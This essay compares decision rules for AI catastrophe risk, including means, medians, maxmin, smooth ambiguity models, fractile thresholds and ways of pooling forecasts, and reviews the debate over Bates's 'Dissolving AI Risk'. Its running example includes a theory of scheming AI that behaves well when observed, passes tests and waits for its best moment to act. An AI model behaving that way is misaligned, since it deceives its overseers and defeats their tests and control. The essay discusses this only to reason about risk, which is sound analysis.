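Suppose a perfect test for theory D exists, and the company doesn't deploy if the test shows that theory D is true. The total risk is then the sum of the contributions from theories A, B and C:

0.45 × 0.1% + 0.30 × 1% + 0.19 × 10% = 2.2%.

The test cuts the risk of catastrophe from 7.0% to 2.2%. There is a 94% chance that it rules out theory D, in which case the mean risk of deploying becomes 2.4% (2.245% divided by 0.94). The median stays at 1%, so a person who looks only at the median would see no benefit from this result. With a less reliable test that half of the scheming systems passed, the total risk would be 4.6%.

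The test's value depends on whether its result could change the decision. With a benefit of 1 and a harm of 30, the company wouldn't deploy without the test but would deploy after a clear result, and this plan has an expected value of +0.27. With a harm of 50, as in the earlier deployment example, the test for theory D is worth nothing, because theory C alone is enough to rule out deployment. A test that identified the true theory would be worth 0.58, because the company could then deploy whenever theory A or B was true.

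Someone certain that the risk is 7.0% should act like someone with the four-theory distribution when making a single choice, but could not benefit from any test of the theories.

### When the mean itself may change

The National Academies panel limited its case for the mean to projects during which the mean will stay about the same, for instance because little new information is expected. The rule comes from a 1995 study by the engineer Daniele Veneziano, which adds that if the mean may change, the decision should account for how.

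If new research raises the estimated hazard above the legal limit, the owner of a finished building faces an expensive refit. If research lowers the estimate, the owner gains very little, because the extra steel is already in place. So even if upward and downward revisions balance on average, it pays to build stronger than the present estimate requires.

On this account, uncertainty matters only to the extent that somebody might resolve it during the project. If no research will ever reduce it, the mean won't change, so its present value is a sufficient guide however large the uncertainty is.

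Veneziano, Agarwal and Karaca, in *Seismic Design Under Time-Varying Epistemic Uncertainty and Safety Constraints*, quantified this for two buildings in Los Angeles, comparing eight designs for a nine-storey steel building and nine for a two-storey concrete one. Design 1 in each set only just met the regulations. They assumed that earthquakes and new studies would each change the estimated hazard about once every 20 years, and that earthquakes and safety reviews would each change the legal limit about once every 40. Strengthening a finished building cost 15% of its original price, plus twice what the same protection would have cost at the start.

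On these assumptions, the best design was number 6 for the low building and number 7 for the tall one. For the tall building, design 7 cost about 5% more than design 1, and its estimated rate of collapse was about 32 times lower. Adding that protection at the start cost $587,000, compared with about $2.8 million to add it to a finished design 1. With the legal limit and the estimated hazard held fixed, design 1 became the best low building, and designs 3 to 7 did about equally well for the tall one. Much of the case for building stronger therefore came from the chance that the limit and the hazard estimate would change. Veneziano and colleagues set some of the model's inputs by judgement, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

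When the owner of a low building could choose how far to strengthen it later, the best plan was to begin with design 4 and upgrade to design 7 if needed, rather than build cautiously from the start. This plan works because the owner can still correct an inadequate building. In *Decision making with epistemic uncertainty under safety constraints* (2009), the same three engineers conclude that the best decisions depend on the total uncertainty and how it changes over the project's life, not on which parts of it come from chance and which from ignorance.

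The problem is worse for AI developers, because nobody can strengthen safeguards after a permanent loss of control. Suppose deployment brings a benefit of 1 and a catastrophe causes a harm of 10. The perfect test for theory D will be ready in a year, and deploying now would bring a tenth of the benefit during that year.

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Deploy now, with no way back | +0.30 |
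| Wait for the test, and deploy if it rules out theory D | +0.62 |
| Deploy now, and withdraw safely if the test finds theory D | +0.72 |

The mean risk of deploying today is 7.0% in every row. Someone who compared it with the 10% limit that these costs imply would deploy at once, even if withdrawing later were impossible, and would lose half of the value that waiting offers. Waiting would still be better if it reduced the benefit by up to 45%. If the company can withdraw in time, starting now is best, but this assumes that theory D would produce no catastrophe in the first year. If the chance of one under theory D is more than about one in six, waiting is best again. Refusing to deploy can also cause permanent harm, such as deaths that a medical system would have prevented, and the same calculation should include it.

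The means in this table are averages over whole plans, including what the company would do after each test result. Calculating them requires the weights, the conditional risks and some idea of what future evidence could show. The panel thought that forecasting future changes in the mean would be too demanding even for critical facilities. It suggested reporting each expert's mean hazard separately instead, since today's disagreement among experts gives some indication of where the consensus could move. The panel admitted that this assumes new evidence will prove one of the present experts right.

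### Ellsberg's urns

All of these calculations use the weights as ordinary probabilities. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described choices that many sensible people make but that no set of probabilities can explain.

One of the experiments uses two urns, each with 100 balls that are either black or white. The first has 50 of each. You don't know the proportions in the second. You choose an urn and a colour, and win a prize if a ball drawn from that urn has that colour. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but many would rather bet on the first urn than the second. If they prefer black from the first urn to black from the second, they seem to think that the second urn's chance of black is below 50%. But they make the same choice for white, which implies that its chance of white is also below 50%, and the two chances must add up to 100%. This is ambiguity aversion, a preference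 for known odds over unknown odds with the same mean.

A simple argument against the preference is that if you toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, your chance of winning from the second urn is exactly 50%, whatever it contains. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, reply that the urns are a misleading example. Nothing distinguishes black from white, so one half is the natural probability, but most real questions have no such symmetry. When they entered the details of a hypothetical 70-year-old smoker into five online calculators of heart-disease risk, the answers ranged from 25% to 53%, even though doctors have plenty of data on heart disease.

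They also argue that the standard axioms require people to have a probability but don't specify which one. It may be more rational to admit not knowing than to base an important decision on an arbitrary number. Economists have since developed several decision rules for people in this position. Heal and Millner (2017) describe these as models for "informationally poor environments" and discuss their use for climate change and biodiversity loss.

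### From the worst case to a smooth penalty

The best-known rule is maxmin expected utility. The decision-maker considers a set *C* of probability assignments, works out the expected utility of an option *f* under each, and judges the option by the lowest result:

*V*(*f*) = min E_P[*u*(*f*)], taking the minimum over every *P* in *C*.

Here *u* is utility and E_P is the average under the assignment *P*. The decision-maker picks the option with the highest *V*. Gilboa and Schmeidler showed in 1989 which preferences lead to this rule. Their most distinctive condition is that if two options are equally good, choosing between them at random is at least as good as either. The coin toss over the unknown urn is an example, because it protects the bettor against an unlucky mixture of balls.

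If the set consists of the four theories, deployment is worst under theory D, so a maxmin decision-maker acts on a risk of 80%. The weights don't affect this figure, which would still be 80% if theory D had a weight of one in a million, as long as the decision-maker kept it in the set.

The maxmin result therefore depends on what goes into the set. If the set contains every weighting that gives theory D between 0.02 and 0.10, instead of the theories themselves, maxmin uses 10.1%, the highest mean any of those weightings gives. Gilboa and Marinacci point out that a small set could reflect good information or a less cautious temperament, and choices alone don't show which.

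A milder rule mixes the worst case with the best:

*V*(*f*) = *a* × (lowest expected utility) + (1 − *a*) × (highest expected utility).

When *a* is 1 this is maxmin, and when *a* is 0 only the best case counts. With *a* at one half, the example gives a risk of about 40%, halfway between 80% and 0.1%. Deploying under a 2% limit would require an *a* below about 0.024. Gilboa and Marinacci report that theorists found the rule surprisingly hard to justify from axioms, though it looks like a natural compromise. The rule also uses only the two extreme theories, so the result is the same whether most of the weight is on B or C.

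Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that uses all the theories and their weights:

*V*(*f*) = Σ *w*ᵢ φ(*U*ᵢ),

where *U*ᵢ is the expected utility of the option under theory *i* and φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, the rule gives the same choices as the mean. If φ curves downwards, a bad theory lowers the total by more than an equally good one raises it, and the person is averse to ambiguity. An advantage of this model is that the weights describe what the person believes, while φ describes how much they dislike not knowing.

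For a simple example, let the utility under each theory be minus the conditional risk, and let φ penalise the square of that risk. The average of the squares is

0.45 × 0.001² + 0.30 × 0.01² + 0.19 × 0.1² + 0.06 × 0.8² = 0.0403.

The square root of 0.0403 is 0.201, so this person acts as if the risk were known to be 20.1%. Theory D contributes 95% of the sum. Here the average of squares represents the person's attitude to unknown odds, although the same calculation earlier gave an ordinary probability, the 4.0% chance of two monitors failing together.

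The result depends on the function chosen. A common choice is φ(*x*) = −e^(−*kx*), where a larger *k* means more aversion. The person then acts on a risk of 9.3% when *k* is 1, 29.4% when *k* is 5 and 65.9% when *k* is 20. The figure approaches the mean of 7.0% as *k* approaches zero, and the maxmin figure of 80% as *k* grows without limit. The smooth model can therefore justify almost any figure in that range, and a regulator can't determine which *k* to use from the evidence about AI. An agency that decides for millions of people needs a better reason for its choice than taste, which is enough for a private investor.

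In *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (2022), Denti and Pomatto supply axioms for the smooth model and study a special case in which the decision-maker believes that data could eventually reveal the true theory. That belief seems reasonable for theory B, which predicts visible failures, but much more doubtful for theory D, which predicts observed good behaviour.

Like the fractiles, these rules give different answers if an analyst relabels ignorance as chance. With a single model in which the types arise by chance, maxmin and the squared penalty both give 7.0%. When the models are specified in full detail, so that no chance is left, maxmin gives 100% and the squared penalty gives 26.5%.

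### "95% confident that the risk is below *x*"

Safety rules and some reviews of AI developers ask for a stated level of confidence that a risk is below a limit *x*. This requirement applies to an upper fractile of the risk estimates. If the required confidence is 95%, the system passes when theories with at least 95% of the weight put the risk at or below *x*.

This partly resembles maxmin. The analyst in effect sets aside the most dangerous theories, up to a combined weight of 5%, and then assumes that the most dangerous remaining theory is true. Gilboa and Marinacci describe a related rule in which the decision-maker considers only probability assignments held with at least a minimum confidence. Among these, the ones held with less confidence are less likely to determine the result.

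But once a theory lies beyond the fractile, neither the risk under it nor the harm it would cause has any further effect. The table compares the rules under the original weights and after 5 points of weight move from theory D to theory B.

| Rule | Risk acted on, original weights | After moving 5 points from D to B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.0% | 3.1% |
| Squared penalty | 20.1% | 9.1% |
| Half worst case, half best case | 40% | 40% |
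| Maxmin over the four theories | 80% | 80% |
| 95th percentile | 80% | 10% |
| Average over the worst 5% of the weight | 80% | 24% |

In the last column, theory D still has 1% of the weight and a conditional risk of 80%. The 95th percentile would be 10% whether that risk was 10%, 80% or 100%. Maxmin has the opposite problem, since it depends on theory D's risk but not on its weight. The mean and the squared penalty depend on both.

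An upper-fractile rule can therefore approve the more dangerous of two systems. Suppose a regulator requires 95% confidence that the risk is no more than 1%. One developer gives 96% of the weight to a theory on which the risk is 0.1%, and 4% to a theory on which catastrophe is certain. Its system passes, with a mean risk of 4.1%. Another developer is sure that its system's risk is 2%, and that system fails. Approving systems separately can also let risk accumulate, as it does with medians. Two unrelated systems that each have a 4% chance of being disastrous both pass, but the chance that at least one is disastrous is 7.8%.

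The last row of the table shows a possible repair. The analyst averages the risk over the worst 5% of the weight instead of taking the risk at the 95th percentile. After the change, that 5% consists of 1 point at 80% and 4 points at 10%, which gives an average of 24%. This is also a maxmin rule, where the set *C* contains every reweighting that gives no theory more than 20 times its original weight. It is cautious like the fractile rule but also counts catastrophic risks above the 95th percentile, though someone still has to choose the 5%.

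A high-confidence rule can still make practical sense. Under it, a developer can't pass by averaging a poorly understood danger with a lot of optimism, unless the danger has less than 5% of the weight. The rule also rewards research that narrows the range of plausible theories. A regulator who wants those effects can also limit the mean, to cover risks beyond the fractile.

### Changing plans and refusing information

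The main objection to ambiguity aversion concerns decisions made in stages. The examples here come from *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008), an early draft of *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009).

Another of Ellsberg's urns holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. A maxmin bettor prefers a bet on black, which has a one-in-three chance, to a bet on red, which might have no chance at all. But the same bettor prefers a bet on "red or yellow", which has a two-in-three chance, to a bet on "black or yellow", whose chance could be as low as one in three.

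Now suppose the bettor will win £10 if the ball is yellow, and must add either red or black to the bet. Planning ahead, they add red. Somebody then draws a ball and announces that it isn't yellow. The bettor revises the odds under every possible mixture. The chance of black is now at least one in three, while the chance of red could still be zero, so the bettor switches to black. They end up with "black or yellow", the combination they rejected at the start, and the switch was predictable before the draw.

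A bettor who doesn't foresee the switch might pay a small fee for the chance to carry out the first plan. They would then end up with "black or yellow" minus the fee, and whichever ball is drawn, they would be worse off than if they had taken "black or yellow" for free.

A bettor who does foresee it would rather not hear the announcement. Without the announcement, they stay with "red or yellow", which they value at £6.67. Hearing it would make them switch to a bet they value at £3.33, so they would pay up to £3.33 to avoid hearing it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein remark that a statistician who chose not to look at all the data should feel embarrassed.

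The bettor could resolve to stick to the original plan, but this has a drawback too. Suppose the £10 prize for a yellow ball is an optional extra that costs £3. A maxmin bettor who buys it plans to bet on red if the ball isn't yellow, and one who doesn't buy it plans to bet on black. Once they learn that the ball isn't yellow, both face the same choice with the same information, except that one has already spent £3. If they stick to their plans, their bets differ only because of a cost that can't be recovered, which economics students learn to ignore.

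In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, Siniscalchi (2009) defends the ambiguity-averse bettor. He lists three things one might want from a theory: that it allow any attitude to ambiguity, that people carry out their plans, and that their choices depend only on what can still happen. A theory can have any two of these, but not all three. Ordinary expected utility keeps the last two by giving up the first. On this view, information still has positive value for a bettor who refuses the announcement, but hearing it would remove their ability to commit to a plan, and here the commitment is worth more.

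Siniscalchi agrees that paying the fee and then switching is irrational. But he argues that if people have thought about the other consequences and still hold the same preferences, other people's embarrassment doesn't show that they are mistaken. Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated the point about commitment. They argued that a smoker may throw away cigarettes because the craving is real and won't go away on reflection, whereas the bettor's conflict comes from the bettor's own way of representing uncertainty, which the bettor is free to change.

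For public decisions about AI, the critics have the stronger argument. A regulator has to explain its choices to people who don't share its tastes, and it would struggle to defend turning down a free safety test. But the problem doesn't arise with every test. Suppose the harm is 5 times the benefit and the set contains the four bare theories. A maxmin decision-maker refuses to deploy at first, because of the 80% risk under theory D. If the perfect test rules out theory D, the worst remaining risk is 10% and they deploy, so they have no reason to refuse the test. A regulator that wants to use maxmin would have to check for reversals in each sequence of tests and decisions it plans.

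Al-Najjar and Weinstein also suggest why people avoid the unknown urn. In ordinary life, a stranger who offers a bet on unknown odds may have arranged those odds, so it is sensible to be suspicious. People carry this habit into experiments where nobody is working against them. Under theory D, however, a scheming system would be working against us and would look for the moment when its chances were best. That is a good reason to assume a determined opponent when estimating the conditional risk under theory D, and to raise the 80% if it leaves out the system's choice of timing. But it doesn't make theory D more likely to be true, so it is no reason to treat the theory's weight as 100% instead of 6%.

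## Averaging forecasters: the geometric mean of odds

Someone who spreads their belief over theories A to D assumes that exactly one of them is true. That assumption doesn't apply to two forecasters who give different probabilities of catastrophe. Each may know something the other doesn't, or both may have read the same papers. Many people who study forecasting therefore combine forecasts with the geometric mean of odds instead of the ordinary average. In the four-theory example, this gives 0.8%, compared with 7.0% for the ordinary average.

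### Two ways to average probabilities

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic average,

*P* = Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is each probability and *w*ᵢ its weight. If the *p*ᵢ are the conditional risks of rival theories, the linear pool is the mean risk.

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 80% corresponds to odds of 4 and 10% to odds of about 0.11. To find the geometric mean of odds, raise each forecaster's odds to the power of their weight, multiply the results, and turn the product back into a probability:

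*O* = Π [*p*ᵢ ÷ (1 − *p*ᵢ)]^*w*ᵢ, and *P* = *O* ÷ (1 + *O*).

This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds. For the four theories, *O* is 0.0081 and *P* is 0.80%.

| Change in the four-theory example | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 0.80% |
| Risk under theory A falls from 0.1% to one in a million | 7.0% | 0.04% |
| Risk under theory D falls from 80% to 40% | 4.6% | 0.72% |
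| Risk under theory D rises from 80% to 99.9999% | 8.2% | 1.7% |

In the second row, theory A's risk falls a thousandfold. The linear pool hardly moves because high estimates dominate it, but the geometric mean falls by a factor of 22 because it is much more sensitive to very low estimates. Estimates extremely close to 100% also affect the geometric mean strongly, but few people give them for AI catastrophe.

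With the 2% limit from the deployment example, a developer who used the geometric mean would deploy, making the same mistake as one who used the median.

### What the numbers have to mean

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out which rule gives the correct probability under different assumptions about where the numbers come from. Suppose two sources put the probability of an event at 30% and 80%. If the figures belong to two equally likely cases, only one of which applies, the correct answer is the average, 55%. If both sources started from even odds and then saw independent evidence, multiplying their odds gives the correct answer, 63%. The geometric mean of odds gives 57%, which would be correct if, for example, the two sources had independent evidence but each overstated the logarithm of their odds by a factor of two.

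All these answers are above 50%, so a test that only counted correct yes-or-no predictions couldn't distinguish the rules. For AI risk, the limits that matter are far from 50%, and the rules can give answers on opposite sides of them.

When people have independent evidence, the right answer can lie outside the range of their forecasts. In an example from *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026), two experts start from a shared probability of 80%, or odds of 4. Each sees separate evidence that doubles the odds, and each reports odds of 8, or about 89%. Either average would give 89%. Somebody with both pieces of evidence would double the odds twice, to 16, which is 94%. Multiplying the two reported odds would give 64, because that counts the shared starting odds twice.

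The same arithmetic can push a low forecast up or down. Suppose two people each put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5%. If both started at 1% and found independent reasons for more concern, the combined risk is about 22%. If both started at 20% and found independent reasons for less, it is about 1.1%. If they relied on the same evidence, it is still 5%. We can't tell which figure is right from the two forecasts alone.

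The philosopher Toby Ord makes this point with three cards. A, B and C are each dealt one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. A and B look at their own cards and privately write down the chance that C will win. Both write 50%, which means neither has the king. C therefore has it and is certain to win, even though any average of the two forecasts is 50%.

The choice is much easier for the four theories because only one of them applies. The linear pool is therefore correct, and 0.8% is not the probability of catastrophe for anyone who holds those weights. Even the researcher Jaime Sevilla, who has argued for the geometric mean of odds as the default for merging forecasts, recommends the arithmetic mean for models with mutually exclusive assumptions.

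### The record on questions with known answers

Sevilla's main argument for the geometric mean is that it has been more accurate. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) compared methods using forecasts from more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. An "extremized" version, which raises the pooled odds to a power greater than one to push the probability towards 0% or 100%, did better still.

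The usual explanation for extremizing is that forecasters hold different information. According to *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), even people who study the same articles about an election may use different parts of them. Each person's forecast then reflects only some of the evidence, so the average is not extreme enough. Some of the geometric mean's advantage over the arithmetic mean may arise simply because it usually gives more extreme answers, which tends to make it more accurate whenever a group is underconfident.

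Turner and colleagues (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, corrected individual forecasts for over- or underconfidence, then averaged them on the log-odds scale. This improved the Brier score by 26.7% compared with a simple average, or by 28.2% in a version that allowed for differences between forecasters. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counted as one or zero, so lower is better. Both figures combine the effect of the correction with that of the change of scale.

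A reader of Sevilla's posts tested several rules on about 850 resolved questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. With more weight on recent forecasts, the geometric mean of odds had a lower (better) Brier score, 0.116, than the median (0.121) or the arithmetic mean (0.122). Without that weighting, the geometric mean scored 0.130 and the arithmetic mean 0.138, so weighting recent forecasts more heavily helped about twice as much as changing the average. Extremizing gave mixed results that depended on the power used. The site's forecasters had become much less underconfident over the years, so a power fitted to old questions could easily be too large for new ones.

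That choice has a large effect on very low forecasts. Raising the pooled odds in the four-theory example to the power 1.5 would lower the answer from 0.80% to 0.07%.

Recent tests with AI forecasters give less support to any fixed formula. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested 70 forecasters based on language models on a benchmark of real-world questions, looking for pairs of weaker forecasters that could match the strongest one in their group. Using a linear pool with weights learned from earlier questions, they found a pair that beat the strongest forecaster in 11 of 16 groups and came within 5% of its Brier score in all 16. Adding more models did not reliably help. They also describe a 2026 study by Douven of fifteen language models, in which methods that learned from past forecasts outperformed the classical pooling rules.

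Nobody can learn weights for forecasts of AI catastrophe this way, because there are no past catastrophes to score the forecasts against. A good record on ordinary questions may be some guide to who should get more weight, but it won't show which average to use when one person puts the risk at 0.01% and another at 50%.

The geometric mean of odds has one clear advantage when some answers are careless. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), an AI system makes five forecasts for each question, and a failed attempt counts as 50%. If the other four are 95%, one failure lowers the arithmetic mean by about nine percentage points but the geometric mean by only about four. The gap is much wider for small risks. If four people say 0.1% and a fifth says 50% to mean "no idea", the arithmetic mean is 10.1% and the geometric mean is 0.4%, although anyone who knew what the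 fifth person meant would leave that answer out.

### Updating before or after pooling

Another argument for the geometric mean concerns new evidence. Suppose one forecaster puts a risk at 1% and another at 50%, and both agree that a new test result multiplies the odds by four. We could pool their forecasts and then update the result, or update each forecast and then pool them.

| Order | Linear pool, equal weights | Geometric mean of odds |
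|---|---|---|
| Pool first, then update | 57.8% | 28.7% |
| Update first, then pool | 41.9% | 28.7% |

The geometric mean of odds gives the same answer whether forecasters update on shared evidence before or after their forecasts are averaged, a property called external Bayesianity. The group therefore behaves like one person who updates correctly, which isn't true of a linear pool with fixed weights.

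Critics reply that the weights shouldn't be fixed. Suppose the test gives this result 80% of the time if a catastrophe is coming and 20% of the time if it isn't. The forecaster at 1% then gave the result a 20.6% chance, and the forecaster at 50% gave it a 50% chance. If exactly one of them has the right model, the result is evidence for the second forecaster, whose weight should rise from 0.5 to 0.71. With the new weights, updating first and then pooling gives 57.8%, the same as pooling first.

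So the linear pool passes the test too, provided people also update their trust in each model. The weights were updated this way in the ten-deployment example, where each safe deployment counted against theory D. The geometric mean passes with fixed weights, which is convenient if we have no reason to think one forecaster is right and the others are wrong. But with rival theories, fixed weights would ignore part of what the evidence shows.

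### Very low estimates

Sevilla also argues that the arithmetic mean wastes information from confident forecasters. Suppose an outsider puts a risk at 10% and an insider with good information puts it at 1 in 1,000. The arithmetic mean is about 5%, and it would still be about 5% if the insider had said 1 in 10,000. The geometric mean of odds would fall from 1.04% to 0.33%.

The example is persuasive largely because the insider has better information, which would justify a higher weight under either rule. Without that assumption, the geometric mean's sensitivity to low numbers can look like a fault. Ord gives an example in which one option is worth 10 for certain and another is worth 500 with an unknown probability, which two experts put at 10% and 0.1%. The gamble is worth about 25 using the arithmetic mean and about 5 using the geometric mean. If the second expert instead said one in a billion,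 the gamble would be worth less than the certain option under the geometric mean, even if the prize were a thousand times larger. Ord thinks this is clearly wrong, because there is still a good chance that the first expert is right.

Ord argues that scientific experts often say one in a billion without overwhelming evidence, because they report the result of a calculation and leave out the chance that the calculation is flawed. Ord and colleagues warned about this mistake in their work on flawed arguments, and the geometric mean makes it more damaging.

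A single forecast of zero makes the geometric mean zero, however small that forecaster's weight is and whatever the others forecast. Similarly, one forecast of 100% makes it 100%, and if there is one of each, the geometric mean is undefined. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) explains this by what each pooling method minimises. The linear pool minimises the weighted squared distance from everyone's forecasts. The geometric pool minimises a logarithmic measure, which becomes very large if the pool assigns substantial probability to something that a forecaster considers almost impossible.

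People who use the geometric mean usually deal with this by replacing extreme answers with milder ones, such as 1% instead of zero. But the result then depends on the replacement they choose. If nine people say 10% and one says zero, replacing the zero with 1% gives a pooled risk of 8.0%, while replacing it with 0.001% gives 4.2%.

The geometric mean also breaks the law of total probability, which says that the probabilities of the separate ways an event can happen must add up to the probability of the event. Suppose an AI catastrophe could come from misuse or from loss of control, but not both. One forecaster gives 1% to misuse and 9% to loss of control, and another gives 9% and 1%. Both put the total at 10%, so the pooled total is 10%. Pooling each cause separately gives 3.1% for each, or 6.1% in total (adding before rounding). The linear pool gives 5% for each cause and 10% for the total.

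The geometric mean also depends on how finely an analyst divides up the same beliefs. If the analyst splits the four theories into branches that each have a risk of either zero or 100%, the mean is still 7.0%, but the geometric mean doesn't exist.

Tournament results are weak evidence about these cases because few of the questions involve extreme probabilities. In a 1978 experiment by David Seaver, the two averages performed about equally well, but the individual forecasts were between 5% and 95%, where the two seldom differ much. The Brier score also penalises mistakes about small risks only lightly. If the true risk were 7.0% each time, always forecasting 0.8% would give a Brier score only 0.004 worse than always forecasting 7.0%. It would take roughly 270 independent questions for the difference to reach twice its standard error.

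### Merging opinions within a logic tree

A regulator could combine the two tasks by asking several people about each theory, merging their answers, and then taking the arithmetic mean over the theories. How much the merging rule matters depends on where people disagree.

Suppose two experts accept the original weights but disagree about two of the conditional risks. One puts theory A's risk at 0.1% and the other at one in a million. For theory D, they say 60% and 95%. If the regulator merges their answers for each theory with the geometric mean of odds, then takes the weighted arithmetic mean across theories, the result is 7.3%. Using the arithmetic mean at both stages gives 6.9%. The disagreement about theory A now hardly matters, though it had a large effect on the geometric mean of the whole example.

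A disagreement about theory D's weight matters far more. If one expert gives it 25% and the other 0.01%, the arithmetic mean is 12.5%, and theory D contributes 10 percentage points to the final risk. The geometric mean of odds gives it a weight of 0.57%, and theory D then contributes less than half a percentage point. The regulator would have to find out why the experts disagree. If one of them has made a basic mistake and nobody knows which, the arithmetic mean is the better model. If they have seen different evidence, they should share it and answer again, as experts do in the more demanding seismic studies.

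### "Dissolving" AI risk

The best-known attempt to use the geometric mean for AI risk is Alex Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 essay first published under the name Froolow. Bates wrote it for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropy that put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if advanced AI was invented. The fund gave 3% as an example of an estimate that would greatly change its plans. The essay's main estimate was a 1.6% risk of catastrophe caused by AI that had escaped human control. It later won a third prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, another funder.

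Bates adapted a model from an earlier report by Carlsmith, in which a catastrophe requires every step in a chain to happen. The version in the essay had six steps:

1. There are strong incentives to build advanced AI systems.
2. It is hard to make those systems share human aims.
3. Nobody deliberately instructs a system to cause human extinction, which would be misuse rather than loss of control.
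4. Some systems meet situations in which they seek power in harmful ways.
5. Their power grows until they permanently disempower humanity.
6. The result is an existential catastrophe.

In a survey of people interested in AI risk, 42 respondents gave a probability for each step, assuming the earlier ones had happened. Bates then used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord had applied to why we see no alien civilisations. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random, separately for each of the six steps, and multiplied the six answers together. It repeated this 5,000 times.

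About half of the simulated risks were below 3%, while around 5% were above 50%. The distribution leans towards low values because a high answer later can't offset a low one. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a final answer of 100% leaves the product unchanged.

The geometric mean of odds over the 5,000 simulation results was 1.6%, below the Future Fund's 3% mark. The arithmetic mean of the same results was 9.7%, well above that mark.

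### Why critics preferred 9.7%

Several critics argued that 1.6% can't be the probability of catastrophe if the simulated results represent worlds we might be living in. In 7.6% of the simulations, the risk was above 35%. Those simulations alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the overall probability, which is more than 1.6%.

One critic illustrated the problem with two coins. The first is fair. The second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal chances, and you win only if both land heads. Your chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, which average to the correct probability of 25%. A bet that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose is worth $5 on average. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead gives a probability of 9%, at which the same bet would lose $11 on average.

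The comparison with alien civilisations fails here. If a coin toss decides whether there are ten billion civilisations or none, the average number is five billion, but we can't infer from that average that there is a 50% chance we are alone. If a coin toss decides whether the risk of catastrophe is 3% or 33%, the average of the two, 18%, is the probability of catastrophe.

The other main criticism was that the simulation treated the steps as independent. Suppose an optimist gives 10% to each of the six steps and a pessimist gives 99%. Multiplying each person's own answers gives one in a million for the optimist and 94% for the pessimist, with an arithmetic mean of 47%. Mixing their answers at random produces many chains that are optimistic about some steps and pessimistic about others, a combination neither person believes. The arithmetic mean then falls to 2.6%.

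In reply to critics, Bates calculated what happened without the mixing.

| Method | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from different people, mixed at random | 1.6% | 9.7% |
| Each person's own answers multiplied together | 2.3% | 17.3% |

Keeping each person's answers together nearly doubles the arithmetic mean, though missing answers in the survey may explain part of the change. So the 9.7% probably understates what the respondents believed. Bates acknowledged that any critical flaw in the essay was likely to be its assumption of independence, but thought the correlations in the survey were too weak to overturn its main conclusion.

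The headline figure also depended on the lowest answers. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each step, the geometric mean rose to about 7%. The order of the calculation mattered too. Taking the geometric mean of odds for each step first and then multiplying the six results gives 18.7%. The order made almost no difference with arithmetic means, since multiplying the six averages again gives 9.7%.

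### The reply that the distribution matters more

Bates had a weak preference for the geometric mean but thought either average was defensible, and that arguing about them missed the essay's point, which was that a funder should look at the whole distribution because the best strategy depends on whether the risk is low or high. Bates compared this to buying a house in an area where the yearly risk of fire is said to be 10%. A builder explains that houses wired by one bad electrician have a 50% risk, while the others have about 1%. The owner should find out who wired the house, then sell it if it was the bad electrician and stop worrying if it wasn't.

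This is a good argument for research, for the same reason that a test for theory D can be valuable, but it doesn't support the 1.6% figure. An owner who has to buy insurance before finding out who did the wiring still needs the arithmetic mean for the coming year.

It is also unclear how much research could reveal about the low-risk and high-risk worlds in the simulation. The survey asked for a single number at each step. A respondent might answer 50% because they think the step depends on pure chance, or because they think it is either almost certain or almost impossible but don't know which. Research could change the second estimate a lot and the first hardly at all, but both appear in the data as 50%. The spread of the 5,000 results therefore measures how much the respondents disagreed, which may be very different from how much anyone could learn.

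## How the choice of summary shapes disputes over AI risk

The dispute over Bates's essay was about whether to quote 1.6% or 9.7%, two averages of the same results. The same dispute can arise over surveys of AI researchers. In October 2023 the research organisation AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

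Later writers have taken different numbers from this survey. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for halting the race to superintelligence, cites the 38%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which argues that extinction scenarios deserve serious attention, cites a mean of 14.4% for the next 100 years. Someone who thinks the danger is overblown could just as accurately cite the median of 5%.

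Reporting the share of people above a cut-off is like reporting a fractile, except that the value is chosen first and the percentage is then measured. If 38% of researchers say 10% or more, the 62nd percentile of their answers is at most 10%. But the share doesn't show how far above 10% those answers were. With the other 62% at zero, the mean would be 3.8% if the 38% all said 10%, and 34% if they all said 90%.

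### Surveys with both a mean and a median

A few surveys give both figures.

| Who answered | Median | Mean | Mean ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, October 2023 | 5% | 16.2% | 3.2 |
| 21 people at a machine-learning conference, 2025 | 10% | 18.7% | 1.9 |
| 59 people who work on existential risk, February 2026 | 25% | 34% | 1.4 |
| Audience at a public event at Harvard University | about 50% | 50.5% | 1.0 |

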